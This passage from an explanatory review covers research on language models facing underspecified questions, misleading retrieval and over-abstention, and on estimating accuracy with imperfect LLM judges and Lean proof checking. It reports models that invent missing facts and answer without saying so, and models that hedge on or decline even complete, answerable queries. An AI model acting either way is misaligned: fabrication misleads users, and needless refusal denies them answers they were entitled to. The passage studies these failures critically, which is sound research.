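| | Judge-then-solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Judge-then-solve almost eliminated the gap between detecting and abstaining. But the Qwen model trained this way still missed more than a quarter of the incomplete questions, and either simpler remedy produced most of the same improvement. Judge-then-solve helped the DeepSeek model much more because it also nearly doubled detection.

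The reward used in training partly repeats the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise. For an incomplete question, abstaining earned 1 point and answering earned 0. For a complete question, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1, so a wrong answer was better than none. If a model gets 90% of complete questions right, answering earns more on average until the chance that information is missing exceeds about 66%. Equal penalties for wrong answers and needless abstentions might produce a more cautious model, but it would probably also decline more complete questions.

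*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in five open models given flawed maths problems, including one that used an undefined operation. Although the prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, they did so only 17 to 54% of the time. Some invented the missing details, while others repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit. When the researchers interrupted the repetition and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained in more than half of these cases. Monitoring the models' internal state and intervening during the reasoning raised abstention to between 61 and 78%, and lowered accuracy on answerable problems by at most 2.5 points.

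If much of a model's reasoning after it detects missing information is wasted, training it to stop sooner might help. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information (*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*). People in a small experiment spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones.

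The researchers used a reward that subtracts points for reasoning after the gap first comes up. If a chain has *n* sentences and sentence *m* is the first to mention missing information, the wasted share is (*n* − *m*) / *n*, and the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 · (1 if the final response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 · (wasted share)

A model that mentions the missing information in sentence 5 but abstains only after sentence 20 has wasted 75% of its reasoning and scores 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 6, it scores about 0.92.

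Training four small models this way raised abstention on unanswerable questions by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points (the abstract and the results give different figures) and shortened their reasoning by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 under a simple length penalty. Rewarding only correct responses also improved abstention and reduced accuracy by only 2 points. Much of the gain in abstention may therefore come from practice with unanswerable questions, and the extra term may mainly shorten the reasoning.

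### Patients and clients who leave out facts

These training experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Handler and colleagues tested five better-known models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on medical questions. The models committed to an answer too early in 73 to 96% of cases when a question left out needed context but contained no sign of danger, and in only 5 to 36% when it described something urgent. They evidently responded more to signs of danger than to missing facts.

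In one case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors without giving clear context. Grok 3 listed possible diagnoses and interim advice before recommending follow-up care, and scored 0.08 out of 1 on criteria written by physicians. With a prompt that encouraged caution, it mentioned possible causes briefly, put an examination first and explained when to seek emergency care, which raised its score to 0.75.

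When the same study removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, the models still picked one of the remaining options about 70% of the time. The cautious prompt reduced this to 48%. This result is less relevant to insufficient information, because a model may have all the facts it needs and still fail to reject the options.

Lawyers' clients also leave out facts. Someone might ask whether it is too late to sue over an injury without saying when or in which state it happened. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) consists of 58 complete legal queries and 144 versions with material facts removed, covering 24 US jurisdictions. Practising attorneys annotated what was missing. The main measure, F2, combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight:

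F2 = 5 · precision · recall / (4 · precision + recall)

If five facts are missing and a model names six, two of them correctly, its recall is 0.40, its precision 0.33 and its F2 about 0.38. None of ten frontier models scored above 0.46. Their median recall was 0.44, so a typical model missed more than half of the facts the attorneys had listed.

None of the models both identified the gaps in incomplete queries and answered complete ones directly. Some hedged on every query, including the complete ones, and others invented the missing facts without saying so and answered. A similar legal test described in *Thomson* (2026) has 144 incomplete queries and no complete ones, so it can't distinguish a model that notices missing facts from one that always asks for more.

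Models told to ask a clarifying question don't always ask a useful one. In *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese civil-law consultations, the prompt required a clarifying question and allowed two rounds. A question counted if it was relevant and could be answered from the facts of the case. Claude Opus 5, the best model on this task, asked no such question in 25.8% of the consultations.

One reason may be that models underestimate how much is missing. In logic problems from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, models almost never judged an incomplete problem to be complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model picked the right pair more than 40% of the time. A bad first question did little harm if the second was useful, but the models often stopped asking before they had enough information to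 answer, which was the greater problem.

### Missing passages and misleading ones

A system that retrieves documents can't always ask the user for help, so it has to judge what the search returned. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for such a system to abstain: the evidence may be absent, it may contradict itself, or the system may have cut a document in the wrong place. Of the benchmark's 60 abstention questions, 54 test absent evidence and only three test each of the other reasons.

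*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, August 2026) compared missing evidence with a single false passage. For example, a retrieved passage named Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". In the misleading version, a program replaced her name with "Anne Archer" and put the passage among four others that didn't contain the answer. In the missing-evidence version, none of the five passages contained the answer.

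Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, were told to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing. When given a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average, and up to 74% for one model on one dataset. They repeated the planted name in 63% of these answers. Asking the models to reason first about whether the evidence was sufficient reduced the average only to 37.8%.

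The instruction is about whether the text contains an answer, and the altered passage does contain one. It could even count as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. The models could seldom have known the correct answer from memory, because they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages. They would usually have needed another source to detect the planted name, and the test didn't provide one.

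### The cost of declining too often

Setiawan's results also show that mentioning abstention in the prompt can lead models to withhold correct answers even when the evidence is good. With supportive passages, the models answered 91.7% of questions if the prompt didn't mention abstaining and 79.3% if it did. The instruction removed 378 answers, of which about 205 had been wrong and 173 right. Under the scoring rule, this is a net gain of 32 points if the penalty for an error is 1 point and a net loss of 173 if there is no penalty. The instruction raises the score when the penalty is more than about 0.85 points.

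A stricter method had the model answer twice, once with the passages and once from memory. If the two answers conflicted and the model was reasonably confident in its memory, the system declined to answer. This cut answers based on misleading passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also cut answers based on good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. The system declined half of the questions that the models had answered correctly with good passages.

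If 50 of 1,000 queries retrieved a misleading passage and the other 950 retrieved good ones, the stricter method would prevent about 14 answers based on misleading passages and withhold about 436 based on good ones. Some of those 436 would have been wrong, but few users would accept losing so many answers unless errors were very harmful. The method also failed to improve the ranking of answers by confidence, so it reduced errors mostly by answering less often.

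Judge-then-solve has a much better trade-off. If each error loses 1 point, the original DeepSeek model scores 83.6 points per 100 complete questions and the trained model scores 81.2. On incomplete questions, the original loses 81.4 points per 100 and the trained model loses only 11.5. The training is worthwhile if more than about 3% of queries are incomplete. On a benchmark that doesn't penalize errors, it would only lower the score.

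*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) reports the same trade-off for questions where missing evidence means "no" if the source is complete and "unknown" if it isn't. Prompting models to abstain reduced unjustified "no" answers but increased unjustified "unknown" answers.

### Answering with a warning

A system can warn that its answer may be wrong instead of declining to give one. The warning makes a right answer slightly less useful, since the reader may have to check it, but it can greatly reduce the harm from a wrong one.

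Suppose an unqualified error costs 3 points, as before. With a warning, a right answer earns 0.8 points instead of 1, and a wrong one costs 0.5. The expected score for a warned answer is then 0.8*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), which gives three ranges:

| Chance of being right | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below about 38% | Decline |
| About 38% to 93% | Answer with a warning |
| Above about 93% | Answer without a warning |

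If the system could not add a warning, it would decline everything below 75%. The calculation assumes that readers heed the warning. If they ignore it, an error still carries the full 3-point penalty. Readers will probably learn to ignore warnings if every answer carries one, which is the problem with the models in *InsufficiencyBench* that also hedged on complete queries.

A useful warning specifies what information is missing. "This dose assumes a 10-kilogram dog" tells the owner to check the dog's weight, whereas "consult a professional" could follow any medical question. Asking is better than warning when the user can easily supply the missing fact, and a referral is better when a wrong answer could cause serious harm before anyone checks it.

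Warnings also suit uncheckable queries because the system needs only a rough estimate of *p* to choose one. The 50 to 90% range for the name of Khan's father lies entirely within the middle band, so with these penalties, answering with a warning is the best choice throughout that range. The system could give the name and add that the only source it found, a newspaper obituary, doesn't mention his father. A reader who needs to be sure would then know to ask the family or look for a register in Khan's district.

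## What can be learned about accuracy without an answer key?

The 50 to 90% range for the name of Khan's father was only an assumption. An LLM judge could grade a model's answers about poorly documented people, but without an answer key it would also make mistakes, and nobody would know how many.

### One judge and a 70% pass rate

Suppose an LLM judge reads 1,000 answers and passes 700 of them as correct. It is tempting to report an accuracy of 70%, but some of the 700 may be wrong and some of the other 300 may be right. Let *t* be the judge's true-pass rate, the share of right answers that it passes, and *f* its false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

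pass rate = accuracy · *t* + (1 − accuracy) · *f*

and solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, start from the same relationship, written in terms of a model's failures. Three very different judges can produce the same 700 passes:

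| Judge | *t* | *f* | Right answers | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 700 | 700 | 0 | 70% |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.50 | 500 | 450 | 250 | 50% |
| Strict | 0.75 | 0.20 | 909 | 682 | 18 | 91% |

The pass rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, so it does not identify accuracy. The worst-case bounds for unchecked claims relied on the settled verdicts being right. Here any verdict may be wrong, so a 70% pass rate is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

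Knowing the limits of the judge's error rates narrows the range of possible accuracies. If the judge passes between 80% and 95% of right answers and between 10% and 30% of wrong ones, a 70% pass rate implies an accuracy between 62% and 86%. The gap between the judge's pass rates for right and wrong answers matters most. If it passes 72% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, a one-point change in the overall pass rate moves the estimated accuracy by 25 points.

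A developer could measure the judge's pass rates for right answers (*t*) and wrong answers (*f*) on a benchmark that has an answer key, then use them to estimate accuracy elsewhere. But, like a model's confidence scores, these rates may not carry over to obscure subjects. If *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1 on the benchmark, and 70% of answers to new questions pass, the estimated accuracy is 75%. If the new questions are about obscure people and the judge passes half of the wrong answers, with *t* still at 0.9, the actual accuracy is 50%.

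### Several judges

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate doctors' error rates when several doctors had assessed the same patients and nobody knew who was right. Their method treats the correct assessment of each patient as an unknown variable and searches for the error rates that make the observed assessments most probable. A simplified version with three LLM judges shows why this can work.

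Suppose the judges make their errors independently, and each is as reliable on right answers as on wrong ones. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are *p* and *q*,

agreement = *p* · *q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% agree on 74% of answers (the first and second), 66% (the first and third) and 62% (the second and third). A developer who sees only these agreement rates can calculate the accuracies from them. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and each result is the product of the two judges' values of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is a judge's accuracy. The first judge's value is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. The developer also has to assume that the judges do better than chance, because judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree at the same rates.

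The calculation fails if the judges share their mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time but tend to be wrong about the same answers, so that every pair agrees on 90% of all answers. The formula would then estimate each judge's accuracy at about 95%. Developers train language models on much of the same text, so shared mistakes are likely.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, examined an extreme case, repeated grades from the same model. Seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each graded 250 responses to reasoning questions ten times under three different prompts. If two grades of the same response have a correlation of ρ, then *N* grades contain as much information as

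*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten grades are worth 1.2 independent grades, and a million grades are worth less than 1.3. On the easier of the two question sets, the ten grades were worth between 1.1 and 1.8.

Zhang and Martinez then fitted a Dawid-Skene-style model that treats the ten grades as independent. For each of 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, it gave a 95% interval for the judge's false-pass rate, and none of the intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels. The model also underestimated the judges' total error every time, because it treats ten identical grades as strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

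Adding a parameter for the correlation helped. On the easier set, 19 of the 21 new intervals contained the true value, but they averaged 53 percentage points wide, too wide to be very informative. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the improved model still estimated the sum of the judge's two error rates at about 0.06, when the true value was 0.25.

One of the three prompts withheld the reference answer, so each judge had to solve the problem before grading the response. With this prompt, all seven judges passed wrong responses at least as often as right ones on the harder question set. Without labels, the method has to assume that judges pass right responses more often than wrong ones (*t* > *f*), so no amount of agreement could have revealed the problem. Leading models would probably do better, since these models were fairly small and the researchers switched off extended reasoning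 where they could. Still, people have to use judges without reference answers on questions that can't be checked.

### What disagreement can prove

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes a check that works whether or not judges make the same mistakes. It uses only the fact that two different grades for the same item cannot both be right.

The example has 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. In each comparison, a grader decides which of two models' answers is better or calls a tie. One grade came from GPT-4 and the other from the majority view of the benchmark's creators. The two grades matched on 16 comparisons and differed on 9.

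If every comparison has one right grade, at least one grader was wrong on each of the 9 where the two disagreed. Together they made at least 9 errors, so at least one of them made 5 or more and got at most 20 of the 25 right, or 80%. A developer who needs both graders to be more than 80% accurate can conclude that at least one has failed, without knowing any of the right grades. In general, if two graders disagree on *d* of *n* items, at least one has an accuracy of at most 1 − *d* / (2*n*).

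The alarm does not identify the bad grader, and in this case both fell short. Measured against a vote of human experts, the two graders got 14 and 15 comparisons right, or 56% and 60%. They made 21 errors in total, too many for their 9 disagreements to account for, so they must have agreed on a wrong grade at least twice, which the alarm cannot detect.

Corrada-Emmanuel also incorrectly claims that the two graders' totals rule out both being more than 50% accurate on every type of grade. If the second grader's grades were the answer key, the second grader would be perfect and the first grader would be above 50% on every type, with 3 of 4 right where the first answer was better, 10 of 18 where the second was better, and 3 of 3 ties.

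If the graders had agreed on all 25 comparisons, they could both have been entirely right or entirely wrong. Two copies of the same model might agree on everything. Agreement therefore never proves that any judge is good. Disagreement can still prove that some judge is bad. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), a companion paper, compares the method to a smoke alarm, which cannot find the cause of a fire or put it out.

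### Ranking models instead of scoring them

A developer who wants to choose the better of two models doesn't need to know their exact accuracies. Suppose the same judge passes 70% of model A's answers and 60% of model B's. With the three judges from the first table, the accuracies would be:

| Judge | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70% | 60% |
| Lenient | 50% | 25% |
| Strict | 91% | 73% |

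The size of A's lead is uncertain, but A leads every time. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that the ranking is recoverable on any two-level grading scale, such as right and wrong, if the judge is better than chance and makes errors at the same rates for every model. The ranking is still recoverable when a judge may favour its own answers, provided it treats all other models alike and there are at least two judges and four models.

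The assumption that the judge has the same error rates on both models is strong. Suppose the judge passes 90% of right answers from either model, but 50% of A's wrong answers and only 20% of B's, perhaps because A writes more persuasively. If it passes 70% of A's answers overall and 60% of B's, then A's accuracy is 50% and B's is about 57%, so B is more accurate despite its lower pass rate.

On a scale with three or more levels, the true ranking may be unrecoverable even if the judge treats every model alike. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a partly right one half a point and a wrong one nothing. The judge calls 30% of A's answers right, 50% partly right and 20% wrong. For B, the figures are 40%, 20% and 40%. Two different judges could have given these grades:

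| | A: right / partly right / wrong | A's score | B: right / partly right / wrong | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge makes no mistakes | 30% / 50% / 20% | 0.55 | 40% / 20% / 40% | 0.50 |
| The judge calls a third of partly right answers right | 5% / 75% / 20% | 0.425 | 30% / 30% / 40% | 0.45 |

A is better if the judge is perfect, but B is better if the judge is a little generous. More answers or more judges of the same sort would not show whether the judge is perfect or a little generous.

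Vossler and colleagues explain the difference with geometry. On a two-level scale, each model is a point on a line whose ends are the judge's pass rates for wrong and right answers. Moving the ends changes the distances but not the order of the points. On a three-level scale, each model is a point inside a triangle, and each corner represents how the judge grades answers of one true level. Many triangles fit around the same points, and some reverse the models' order.

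Some three-level rankings are still safe in practice. If a judge marks nearly all of one model's answers right and nearly all of another's wrong, their order is wrong only if the judge is very unusual. Vossler and colleagues therefore tested five benchmarks. On three of them, they used two deliberately modest judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to rank 19 models without an answer key. They then compared the rankings with ones based on answer keys or human scores.

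The usual way to estimate uncertainty in the ranking is a *bootstrap*, which redraws the questions at random many times to see how much the ranking changes. It accounts for luck in the choice of questions but assumes the judges make no errors. The researchers' method also accounts for judges' errors and the possibility that these errors differ between models.

| Benchmark | Levels | Correlation of judges' average ranking with the true one | True ranks inside bootstrap 95% intervals | True ranks inside the new method's intervals |
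|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Two | 0.92 | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU Pro | Two | 0.88 | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | Three | 0.77 | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval | More than two | 0.89 | 73% | 92% |
| MT-Bench | More than two | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |

Averaging the two judges' grades put the models in roughly the right order. The new method's rankings were only slightly better overall, and slightly worse on GPQA, but its intervals were much more reliable. The bootstrap's intervals should contain about 95% of the true ranks, but on the first three benchmarks they contained around half or fewer. For Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the "true" grades came from an LLM judge that had the reference solutions, so they may contain errors.

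When the researchers allowed the judges' errors to differ strongly between models, the rankings on MT-Bench and SummEval barely changed, even though both use more than two levels. The two-level ranking on MMLU Pro changed most, so the number of levels did not determine which rankings were robust. The models on MT-Bench differed so much in quality that the judges' exact error rates hardly mattered.

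### What a small labelled sample adds

Suppose experts grade a random sample of 100 answers and find 80 right, which gives an estimated accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The developer also has an LLM judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones and can grade any number of answers.

The judge's grades help less than one might expect, because the same 100 labels also have to show how often the judge is wrong. Only about 20 of them are wrong answers, so they give a poor estimate of the false-pass rate. By a formula in Shen and colleagues' paper, the best estimate that combines both kinds of grade multiplies the squared error by

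1 − *r*² · (share of answers that only the judge has graded)

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. For this judge, *r*² is about 0.34. An unlimited supply of its grades would therefore reduce the standard error from 4 points to about 3.3, which is what the developer would get from 150 expert labels and no judge. All those free grades are worth about 50 extra labels.

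If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, 10,000 of the judge's grades would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points. Shen and colleagues instead use the labelled answers to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two error rates, then estimate accuracy and both error rates together, keeping the rates within those ranges.

They tested this on a classifier of toxic comments and on unsafe responses from a small language model. The ranges reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% (around 5% for a typical error). Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and handling each group separately reduced the squared error by up to about 30% (around 16% for a typical error). The gains were largest with few labels.

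Bounds that exclude the true value can cause an error that more data does not correct. If the developer in the example assumes that the judge passes 95% of right answers when it really passes 90%, the estimated accuracy approaches 74% as the judge grades more answers, and the estimate looks more precise even though it is wrong.

Zhang and Martinez also added labels for 10% of the responses in each of their 42 combinations. In the 35 where the judge was better than chance, the average error in the estimated share of right responses fell from 12 points to 3. In the other seven, it fell from 27 points to 4. With some very weak judges, labelling only five to seven responses reduced the error from 29 points to 3.

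That last result is too good to expect in practice. Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled responses so that the share that were correct roughly matched the share in the full set, which requires knowing all the answers first. A random sample of seven would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points if half the responses were correct. They acknowledge that their selection overstates the benefit, and report that labelling a random 10% of the items gave a similar pattern in simulations.

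Labels improved the overall estimate of accuracy but not the judgments of individual responses. In the 35 combinations with a better-than-chance judge, the method had an 81% chance of ranking a right response above a wrong one without labels, and a 75% chance with them. If a judge gives right and wrong responses nearly the same grades, a label on one response doesn't help determine whether another is right. A developer might therefore learn that 60% of a model's answers are right without learning which ones.

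A model's accuracy can be estimated with few new labels or none. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 to 100 labelled items with 1,000 unlabelled ones and the confidence scores of several classifiers. On tasks such as predicting hospital admissions and spotting toxic comments, this estimated the classifiers' performance with about a fifth of the error that the labels alone gave. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels for the new data. It trains a program on the records of models that people have already evaluated, and the program predicts how accurate a new model will be on unlabelled database queries or images. This prediction is an extrapolation, and nothing in the unlabelled data shows when it stops being reliable.

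All these methods need labelled items that represent the rest, and the labels have to be right, which assumes that a right label exists. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that people can reasonably disagree on whether a comment is toxic, because it depends on cultural context. The usual practice forces each rater to pick one option and then takes a single verdict as the truth. In a test with five commercial models, this practice selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable rating. The practice would also set off Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm needlessly, since two judges who disagree about such a comment may both be right.

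### When the reference contradicts the judge

A reference answer should make the judge's task much easier, because the judge only has to compare two pieces of text. But the judge may have learned a conflicting answer in training. In the earlier food allergen example, a judge that learned the old count of eight might reject the correct answer of nine, even when given an up-to-date answer key.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing the reference answers in four sets of questions with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, they changed the reference answer from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. They then asked 13 judges to grade two answers against the false reference. The one that matched it should pass, and the original answer should fail. The table shows how often four of the judges graded correctly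 on SciQ, a set of science questions. A random swap uses an unrelated answer of the same type, such as another person, and a plausible swap uses a believable one.

| Judge | Random swap: original reference | Random swap: false reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Plausible swap: false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
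| Qwen3-30B, with long reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Since half of the answers should pass, a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, about the same as GPT-4o after the random swap. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the false reference. They had little trouble when the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own mistaken answer, so they could follow the instructions when the reference agreed with their own answer. Detailed instructions, worked examples and a request to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

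These references were false, so a judge that ignored them was in a sense right about the world, but the test measures whether a judge uses the key it is given. Using the key matters most for questions that people research, where a new source can overturn a common assumption. GPT-5 was barely affected, and long reasoning helped Qwen3-30B a great deal, so the problem may be smaller with current judges. A developer can easily test for it by replacing a few references with false ones.

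The failure also undermines the correction formula, which relies on a single true-pass rate. A judge might pass 95% of right answers when the key agrees with the judge's beliefs and hardly any when it doesn't, so a single rate is inaccurate for both cases. A model that gives newer facts will then look worse than one that repeats the old ones.

### Checks that need no reference answer

People can check some answers without knowing the right answer in advance. If a model is asked for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 and it gives 83 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. Questions asking for the name of Khan's father can't be checked this way, because nothing in the name shows whether it is right.

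Computer code is the most common case where answers can be checked without an answer key. If a model writes a program to sort lists, a tester can run it on thousands of random lists and have another program check that each result is in order and contains the same items as the original list. But these tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes for 2020, 2023 and 2024 but fails for 2100, which is not a leap year.

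A mathematical proof can cover every case at once. *Lean* is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, how persuasive it sounds or whether anybody understands it.

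In the judge formula, such a checker has a false-pass rate of practically zero, so accuracy is the pass rate divided by *t*. Since *t* can't exceed 1, the pass rate is a lower limit on accuracy. If 70% of a model's formal proofs pass, at least 70% are valid. A proof that fails may have only a small gap, and its failure doesn't show that the theorem is false, so the right verdict on the theorem is "insufficient" rather than "refuted".

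In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game has many variables and rules, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from games in which hardly any can. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the result implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is also NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives.

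This problem had no answer key, and human experts could not immediately check the proof. The day after the 372 results were released together, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working towards a proof of the conjecture, told him that the text read as if its author were on psychedelics. A careful referee with only that text would have had to answer "insufficient" for weeks or months. But the proof came with a Lean version, so a computer could determine whether it was valid before anyone had followed the argument.

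Many of the other results had no Lean formalisation. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science and related fields, marks which results have one and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Readers have to judge the results without a formalisation by reading the arguments.

A valid formal proof doesn't show that the formal statement matches the question people wanted to answer. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, and writes the formal statement as "for every number *n*, there are primes *p* and *q* larger than *n* that differ by at most 2". Lean would accept a proof that chooses the same prime for *p* and *q*, which doesn't prove the intended claim. For the Unique Games Conjecture, someone likewise has to confirm that the formal definitions of a game,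 a rule and NP-hardness are the intended ones. Lean can't do this check, but it is a much smaller job than following the argument, because a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

The problem became serious with another OpenAI proof, about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the claim that the theory is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues report that a computer could determine whether the formal proof was valid, but that it was harder to determine whether the proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced. At first, the formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote its own stronger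 tests, and the construction passed them.
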